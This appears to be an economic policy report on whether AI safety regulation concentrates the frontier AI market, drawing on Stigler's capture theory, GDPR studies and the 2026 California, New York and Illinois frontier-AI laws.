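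Falling prices don't show that entry is easy, since established developers can cut prices without new competition. They also take away much of what a follower gains by waiting. At Epoch AI's rates, a developer that matches the leader six months late saves 68% of the training compute, but the price of that capability has dropped by 72% in the meantime. The loss of profit is smaller than 72% to the extent that the follower also pays less to serve each query, and a lower price may bring in more customers. Still, Goldstein and Salib count the saving but not the lower price.

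Customers seem to pay a lot for the best models. Mozilla reported that in September the best open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much. Anthropic still took in about $17 billion that quarter. If buyers had cared only about index points per dollar, Anthropic would have lost most of its customers.

One explanation is that public benchmarks miss some of what customers want. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they and their coworkers kept using Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's software around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and point out that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. On a benchmark of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On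 a test of finding several facts in a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

Open models do better by use than by revenue. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August. OpenRouter isn't representative, because most people who use Claude don't go through it.

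Half of the developers in a survey that Mozilla published used both open and closed models, with 79% using open models and 71% using closed ones. Asked about problems with open models, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or compute, and only 17% said performance wasn't good enough. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones.

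So a lead of three or four months is valuable but temporary, and a leader that stopped improving would soon be competing with models at a third of its price. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 appeared, suggest that followers already limit what the leaders can charge, though competition with OpenAI could also explain them. Lower prices benefit customers, but the leaders keep their premium only by spending heavily on the next model, and a newcomer hoping to join them would have to do the same.

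### Do open weights only move the concentration?

Open weights reduce a developer's control over its model, because the developer can't cut off a customer who already has a copy or charge them more for it. Amodei accepts that they help, but in his August post, which The Code archived, he called them "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they shift the concentration of power towards those with the most compute and chips. A month earlier, in a statement that Anthropic published, he had called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". How much power compute owners gain depends on how much compute that is.

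The newest open-weight models need far more memory than an office computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, and would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the capabilities of frontier models within a year. Anyone with such a card can run roughly last year's best AI without depending on a cloud company, and Amodei's argument gives this too little weight.

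Someone who wants the newest open model usually has to rent it from a host, but several hosts can offer the same model. Fireworks and Together, for example, both run leading Chinese models. Because hosts sell nearly identical products and have no training costs to recover, competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the model. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the price and terms for Claude. Open weights remove that source of market power entirely, rather than moving it elsewhere.

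That leaves the price of chips. When chips are scarce, hosts bid against each other for them, and whoever owns the chips takes most of the gain. Amodei is right about this, but the owners are not quite the frontier developers he named, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Cloud computing is less concentrated than the market for models, so a shift of power to cloud companies could leave customers with more choice than they had before. Chip design is much more concentrated, so a shift to chip designers would leave them with less.

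Three days before Amodei published his reply, PPC Land counted 77 organisations that had signed the July letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) noted that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, also signed. These companies sell chips or computing time, and people buy more of both when good models are free, so their support for open weights is what one would expect if Amodei were right about who benefits. Their commercial interest doesn't make the letter's argument about competition wrong. Amodei agreed that open models can widen access and give customers more control, but he disagreed with the claim that they necessarily make AI safer.

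Konwinski is also closer to Amodei than he might seem, because his plan depends on money for compute at least as much as on openness. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons that would give independent scientists state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale compute. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest private budgets, and hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose open protocols. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and use, whereas a frontier model needs expensive machines every time somebody runs it.

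Open models themselves come from only a few companies. Meta's chief executive made the case for them in a 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but the company later backed away from that strategy. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer open models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can run and modify these models but can't rebuild them. For newer models, outsiders depend on companies that can afford the training to keep releasing them for free.

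Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

A law could secure the supply of open models. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, an engineer's appeal to Amodei, proposes that any model a company offers to the public must have open weights. This would spread existing models widely, but Gold expects it to slow the frontier down, and it probably would. Rivals could sell a developer's new model on the day it came out, so the developer would have trouble earning back the cost of training and much less reason to fund new models.

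### Four futures for the market

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: models are cheap, and value moves to applications | Brent Crude AI: a few large producers sell much the same thing, and value moves to infrastructure |
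| **Models different** | Specialized Frontiers: many niches, each protected by its own data | Big AI: a few developers earn oligopoly profits |

Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify frontier developers' current valuations. Compute and chip providers gain in all four scenarios, which supports Amodei's point that open models leave another part of the industry in a strong position.

The evidence on followers puts today's frontier somewhere between Big AI and Brent Crude AI. Competing there takes billions of dollars. The models are similar enough that followers hold prices down, but different enough that Anthropic can charge much more than followers do. The market for older capabilities already looks like Generic AI. A customer who needs only what the best model could do a year ago can choose from many sellers and pay a small fraction of the original price.

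Gahntz doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They all assume that most AI will keep running in large data centres, which is partly why compute providers win in every one. Compute providers can also gain without having market power. Chip sales could grow in every scenario while Google and Huawei take business from Nvidia. If good models became small enough to run on customers' own machines, chipmakers would still have chips to sell, but cloud companies could lose much of their AI business.

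## Checking how regulation can concentrate an industry

Sacks takes his theory of regulatory capture from George Stigler, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago. In his best-known article on the subject, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the rules that govern them, and that those rules work mainly for their benefit. The article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

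Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would want rules when it could ask for money. He answered that newcomers would share the money. If a government paid every trucking company $1 million a year, people would start trucking companies until the subsidy was spread thin. A limit on the number of companies keeps the benefit with those already in business. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voters can't hold a referendum on every licence, and few have reason to keep track of a rule that costs each of them a few dollars.

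Stigler tested his approach on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so trucks competed less with trains), and where roads were good. These three factors explained about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which road quality wasn't statistically significant. The first two factors reflect private interests, but the third reflects a sensible public concern about road damage. His evidence therefore fits a mixture of motives better than it fits his sweeping conclusion. An anniversary essay in ProMarket gives that conclusion as the main example of his overclaiming.

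Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's softer view that a rule can do good overall and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far better than small ones can. Many small banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 made banks safer but more expensive to run.

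Bruce Yandle explained how a rule can serve an industry even though many of the rule's supporters mean well. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected companies to want the costly ones gone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. The title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close that day.

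The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of AI regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and established developers to the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that the results are the same whatever their motives.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a leading firm gains from a measure that raises its own costs when the market price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $1 to small rivals' cost of each unit and 20 cents to the leader's. If the price rises by 60 cents, the leader earns 40 cents more on each unit it sells. Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs requires no initial losses, and the rivals don't have to go out of business for the leader to gain.

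That calculation depends on costs that rise with output. Earlier theory concentrated on these variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. A safety test is a fixed cost, so it gives surviving rivals little reason to raise their prices. The leader therefore gains mainly if the test is expensive enough to make a rival leave the market or keep one from entering.

### Four ways a rule can keep rivals out

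The most familiar way regulation can concentrate an industry is by imposing a fixed compliance cost. The table shows four invented companies that each make a profit of 8% of revenue before a rule costs each of them $10 million a year. The last column shows the result if companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt, which is the threshold Amodei gave for California's law.

| Revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit with no exemption | Profit with the exemption |
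|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $800 million | $790 million | $790 million |
| $520 million | $41.6 million | $31.6 million | $31.6 million |
| $480 million | $38.4 million | $28.4 million | $38.4 million |
| $50 million | $4 million | −$6 million | $4 million |

Without the exemption, the rule turns the smallest company's profit into a loss but barely reduces the largest company's profit. The exemption solves that problem but creates a smaller one for companies near the threshold. A company just under the threshold makes a profit of about $40 million, and once it crosses the line it needs revenue of $625 million to make that much again. This would matter little to a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in early 2026, but a specialist growing by 5% a year might prefer to stay under the threshold.

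Licensing limits entry directly, because an agency can refuse a licence even to a newcomer that can afford to comply with the rules. Stigler reports that the federal agency that insures American banks used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry by 60%. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the amount of freight grew enormously. By the end of that period, the government was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences.

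Legislators can also write a rule around what established firms already do. Yandle's example is a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in England to have the dimensions London weavers used, so only weavers elsewhere had to change. This can happen without corruption, because an official who wants to know how to test an AI model will probably ask the companies that already test them. R Street Institute warns that such companies could use their expertise to define legal categories that shift the burden onto others. Yandle adds that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. This makes regulators less likely to grant exemptions or let a newcomer meet the same goal in a different way.

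Sacks's argument about a "DMV for AI" depends on approval delays. Kahn quotes him describing "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delays they caused, made natural gas sold across state lines 5% to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. Waiting could cost an AI developer much more. If the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, it drops by almost half in three months, and the price a developer can charge will tend to fall with it.

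But a delay doesn't always favour the leaders. If every new model waits three months, the followers are as far behind as before. Established developers gain if they have an approved model to sell in the meantime, or if their experience with the examiners gets their new models approved sooner. If only the most capable models have to wait, the followers gain time to catch up.

### What Europe's data protection law did

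The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018, so researchers have a clear date from which to look for effects.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 leading websites throughout that year, posing as a visitor from France. They recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and the HHI of the supplier market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

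These HHI values are far below the levels that worry antitrust agencies, partly because one site can use many suppliers. Google's advertising platform had a share of only about 14.5%, even though it reached 78% of the sites. The change in HHI is more informative than the level, and its timing strongly suggests that the law caused it, since three-quarters of the drop in suppliers came within days of the deadline.

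But by the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall HHI were back where they started, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could be less careful. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. They didn't observe prices either, so they can't tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

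The smaller suppliers probably lost business because websites dropped them, not because regulators or compliance costs forced them out. The websites may have thought a large supplier was legally safer, which isn't one of the usual four causes. Similarly, a bank worried about liability may choose the best-known AI developer, and exempting small developers from a safety rule would not reassure it.

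The law didn't make tracking on phones less concentrated either. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, studied nearly two million Android apps and found that tracking by outside companies had changed little and a few large companies still dominated it.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) attributes a much bigger effect to the law. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps weren't all worthless. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

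Kollnig and Binns (2022) think that Google's own policies explain much of this. In their response, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (published by the University of Oxford, 2022), they point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, even though the GDPR applied there too.

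Apple's store is an imperfect comparison, because Apple had been removing old apps all along and had no backlog to clear. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the law probably drove out some apps, but the survey doesn't support a figure anywhere near a third of the store. The number of apps also doesn't measure concentration, since a store could lose a million apps that hardly anyone used without the largest developers gaining much.

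### Compliance costs and entry in the United States

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much firms spend on wages for compliance by combining data on the occupations at individual workplaces with information on how much of each occupation's work involves following government rules. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% to 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, and the total reached $239 billion in 2014.

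Medium-sized firms bear the heaviest compliance costs relative to their size. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that firms with around 500 employees had costs 47% higher than small firms and 18% higher than large ones, which means large firms had costs about 25% higher than small ones. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest firms would bear the heaviest burden. The suggested explanation is that exemptions and lighter enforcement protect the smallest firms, while the largest can spread their fixed costs over more business.

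This supports Amodei's view that exemptions can protect small competitors. It is less reassuring about medium-sized firms, which are often best placed to challenge the leaders. The method also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, though these make up under 9% of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing, according to industry surveys cited in the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. More seriously, the study can't count companies that regulation deterred from opening, because they have no payroll. Wages are also a poor measure for AI developers, which spend more on compute than on staff.

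The research closest to Sacks's argument is Gutiérrez and Philippon's *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019). They used Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* describes q as a measure of expected profit per unit of entry cost. Until the late 1990s, more new firms entered American industries where q was high, but the connection then disappeared. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that lobbying and regulation could explain the change, while growing returns to scale couldn't. They also found that regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms compared with large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

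The study's case against returns to scale is weaker than its case for regulation. *The Failure of Free Entry*, a Cato Institute research brief on the study, acknowledges that the industry-level estimates have limited statistical power because each industry has only one time series, although estimates for individual firms pointed the same way. The study also covers the whole economy before the generative AI boom. Frontier AI could easily be an exception because training is so expensive. High expected profits have attracted newcomers to AI, such as xAI.

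### Rules that opened markets

Some regulation has made entry easier. AT&T once owned the local lines that most American callers used, so a new long-distance company could reach few customers without connecting to them. *Exclusion and Antitrust* cites a 1983 case, *MCI v. AT&T*, in which AT&T was liable for raising such entrants' costs. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 later made interconnection a general duty of telephone companies. New technology also made entry easier. Yandle points out that microwave and satellite links had made AT&T's wires less important, but a company using those links still had to connect to its rival's network to reach the rival's customers.

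The 1996 act also required local telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. American mobile companies had to do the same from November 2003. The economist Minjung Park estimated that within seven months prices had fallen by about 7% on plans with the most minutes, but by only 1% on those with the fewest. Number portability helped even customers who stayed, because their company had more reason to fear losing them.

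The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it much easier to sell generic copies of approved drugs. Many makers of generics had previously needed to run their own clinical trials. Under the act, a company can rely on the original maker's trials if it shows that its copy delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. In return, the act gave the original makers longer patents to make up for time lost in testing and approval. Generics filled about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about 90% today, although pressure from insurers and state laws on substitution also contributed. The expensive trials required for new drugs favour large companies, but the same agency also administers the shortcut for generics, which helps competitors copy old drugs.

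These cases support Amodei's claim about "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes", in the post that The Code archived. In each case, though, the law gave competitors a right to something that had protected the incumbent: its network, its customers' phone numbers or its trial results. An exemption from safety testing is much weaker, because it only keeps a new rule from adding to the cost of entry, and a challenger still has to pay for training. An AI law closer to Hatch-Waxman might give rivals a right to distil a model after its developer had some months of protection.

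Stigler, whom Sacks cites against Amodei, also observed that regulators tend to give small firms a larger share than the market would. For example, small refiners received proportionally larger oil import quotas. But those quotas went to existing refiners. Protecting small incumbents can spread power among more firms without making it easier for new ones to enter.

### Telling capture from ordinary regulation

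Checking whether a rule's text fits its stated purpose is more revealing than asking who wrote it, since companies often help draft technical rules simply because they understand the technology. In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited truck loads to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change the damage it does to the road, but a truck competes with the railway only if it carries goods between stations.

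Exemptions also show whom a rule favours. An exemption for small or new companies is evidence against capture, unless the threshold is so low that every serious challenger exceeds it. If the rule instead exempts companies or products already on the market, that is evidence of capture, because newcomers then have to meet a standard that incumbents don't.

Regulatory capture is more likely if leading companies defend a rule and their challengers oppose it. But a leader may support a mild rule because it fears a harsher one, as R Street Institute acknowledges. Challengers also have reason to oppose any rule that costs them money, even a useful one. Challengers' objections deserve more weight when they accept the rule's goal and can name a cheaper way to reach it.

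A change in how many companies enter an industry is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to interpret, as the dispute over Google's app store showed. Fewer entrants may also be what the public wanted, if the missing companies would have sold unsafe products. The important number is how many companies could have met the safety standard but did not enter. Trucking came closest to providing that number, because thousands of rejected applicants left a record. An agency that tests AI models could create a similar record by publishing which developers applied, how long each one waited and why any of them failed.

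## Weighing the AI rules: what they cost and whom they bind

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. These laws mostly require disclosure, and none requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The European Union demands more, while the US government has relied on voluntary agreements.

The three state laws share two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European law has no revenue test.

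| Law | Thresholds | Duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours, register, and share the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
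| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | About 10^23 operations; 10^25 for the fuller duties | Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

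New York's registration rule looks a little like a licence. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. But the bill lists no grounds for refusing a filing, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Does SB 53 exempt everyone under $500 million?

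Amodei wrote in August that SB 53 and the failed bill before it "completely exempt" companies below a certain size. For nearly all small companies this is right, because they never train a model with 10^26 operations. A company that does train one has duties whatever its revenue. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires it to:

- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model
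- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who work on safety report serious dangers without punishment

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also interprets the law as requiring developers below $500 million to publish the transparency report. These duties are light. The report needs only seven items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and a developer can include them in documentation it already publishes. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could not be fined under it for skipping the report. An employee whom it punished for reporting a danger could still sue and recover legal fees. So Amodei's "completely" is wrong, but the remaining duties would cost a small developer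 very little.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and cost just over $5 million. The threshold is 30 times higher, so reaching it would cost roughly $160 million at the same price per operation. The smaller frontier developers, which can spend that much with less than $500 million in revenue, are therefore probably start-ups with rich investors. The revenue test protects competition, but it also means that California would not require a safety framework from a start-up that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing, even if its model were as dangerous as Google's.

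Companies that only build on other developers' models are generally outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that using, hosting or licensing someone else's model, or building applications on it, doesn't make a company a frontier developer under the RAISE Act.

### From SB 1047 to lighter laws

The dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set the pattern for later ones. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and stay able to shut their models down. The state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that led to serious harm, and up to 30% for later ones.

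OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and defenders of open models feared that developers would be liable for what others did with downloaded weights. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. His objection conflicts with the complaint about regulatory capture, because covering smaller models would bring more small developers under the law.

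A working group of experts then recommended an approach based on transparency, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote SB 53 to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million on a $1 billion training run.

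New York's law also became lighter. The 2025 version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final version replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The new threshold helped well-funded start-ups with few sales, and the lower fines helped the leading companies. But the law also lets a new state office write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the duties could still grow without another vote.

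The European law applies to much smaller developers. A developer that uses more than roughly 10^23 operations to train a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although free open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is above that threshold but below the 10^25 at which the fuller duties begin. The fines could also weigh more heavily on small companies. The maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for any company with revenue below €500 million. A company with revenue of €20 million could in principle be fined 75% of it. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so such a fine is unlikely, but an investor might still worry about it.

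### What compliance costs compared with training

Few published estimates exist of what these laws cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for a high-risk AI product costs €193,000 to €330,000. The duties on frontier developers are different, but they also involve writing procedures, keeping records and making someone responsible. The second row of the next table uses the top of that range, converted to dollars and rounded. The other rows are assumptions.

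| Yearly compliance bill | Share of a $5 million run | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, for short reports | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $400,000, for a quality management system | 8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $5 million, for ten specialists at $500,000 each | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $20 million, with extensive outside testing | 400% | 20% | 2% |

What the state laws require depends on the size of the training run and the developer's revenue. A $5 million run is far below 10^26 operations, so the laws require nothing of its developer. A $100 million run is near the threshold, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would only have to write the short reports. The developer of a $1 billion model probably belongs in the third row of the table. On these assumptions, the state laws cost no developer much more than half a percent of a training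 run. Critics usually have in mind a law that applies the third row's requirements to every developer, which would double the cost of a $5 million model. The threshold a legislature sets therefore matters much more than the number of reports it requires.

The companies covered by the threshold will also change even if the threshold doesn't. If the price of compute halves, 10^26 operations will cost about $80 million instead of $160 million, and more companies will reach the threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. A follower that needs a tenth of the leader's compute stays outside the state laws until the leader's model takes 10^27 operations. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

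The cost of Illinois's audit is the hardest to predict. Illinois became the first state to require an audit when its governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, says that developers who already comply in California and New York need only modest adjustments before the audits start. The firm also expects a shortage of auditors, since financial auditors know little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

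A shortage of auditors would raise the price for everyone, but newcomers might be hurt most. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company must hire an auditor starting just 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. By then the established developers may have booked the few firms that can do the work.

### Voluntary federal testing

Federal testing began with agreements rather than a law. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced that several leading developers would give it access to their models before release, according to EY. On 2 June President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). Under the order, the government asks developers of models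 with advanced hacking abilities for early access, but the text explicitly bars reading this as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

The White House had pulled a similar plan in May after Sacks raised concerns, according to NOTUS. The final order shortened the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, which Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called a victory for the industry. The best open model was 93 days behind the frontier in early December. If the leaders held back each new model for 90 days and followers didn't, nearly all of that lead would disappear, while a 30-day wait would remove about a third of it. Leading developers that expected to benefit from the review would have had little reason to want it shortened.

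In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It didn't publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the tests look for, but it hurts competition because newcomers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, while developers already working with the government presumably know what the tests involve.

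Then, on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president presented it as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord has no direct cost for companies outside it, but cautious customers may see the six signatories as the safe choice, much as websites kept using Google when the GDPR made them nervous about their suppliers.

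### A regulator that could block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Its power would cover only those risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

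In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argued that only rich companies could afford such testing and that a ten-person start-up could not manage the compliance. Whether a start-up that small would have to comply depends on the threshold. Few ten-person companies have $160 million to spend on a training run, and those that build on someone else's model wouldn't have to test it under rules like the existing state laws. Miller makes a better argument about open models. If testing kept them off the market, start-ups would have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic instead, so the rule would cost them money even if it didn't apply to them.

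Amodei replies that the tests he supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for the rest, and that this helps challengers. It does help those that stay well behind, but in the same August post he also supported testing open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". There is a good safety reason for this, since dangerous abilities are no safer when the developer is small. Still, the lighter treatment would end just as a challenger became a serious rival.

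Open models would also take longer to approve. A government can order Anthropic to withdraw a model that runs on rented servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so examiners would need to be surer before allowing an open release. A Chinese developer could publish its weights abroad without seeking approval, in which case the delay would fall mainly on American open models, which are already further behind.

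Amodei's own essay gives some support to Sacks's main objection, the queue for approval. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and warns that a flood of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He argues that applications of AI need faster approval while AI itself needs more scrutiny. But an agency that tests AI could also be overloaded, given how often the leading developers release new models. Authorising several private testers would shorten the wait, but testers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

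In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, that would audit safety and check compliance with standards. Amodei supports the idea, which is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. An industry body could hire experts faster than a government agency, but the companies with the most to gain would also provide most of its budget. FINRA reserves board seats for small firms, and an AI version would need a similar rule, along with published standards, to keep the leading developers from dominating it.

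### Slowing the frontier and the antitrust waiver

Amodei's August post also discussed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would control the pace of the very best models without constraining developers that were catching up, and would hurt the leaders' business. In September the idea became a legal dispute. The Associated Press reported that month that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss safety, but that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said such work need not wait for one ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown").

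Developers might want a waiver because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell or to stop improving it, and such agreements can be very profitable. If Anthropic had halved its compute spending on training and research in the third quarter of 2026, it would have saved an estimated $1.1 billion to $3.7 billion, easily enough to turn its operating loss into a profit. (Much of the compute is under contract, so Anthropic would have had to sell it or use it to serve customers to realise the saving.) But its sales would have held up only if its rivals had slowed down too, because customers might otherwise have switched to them.

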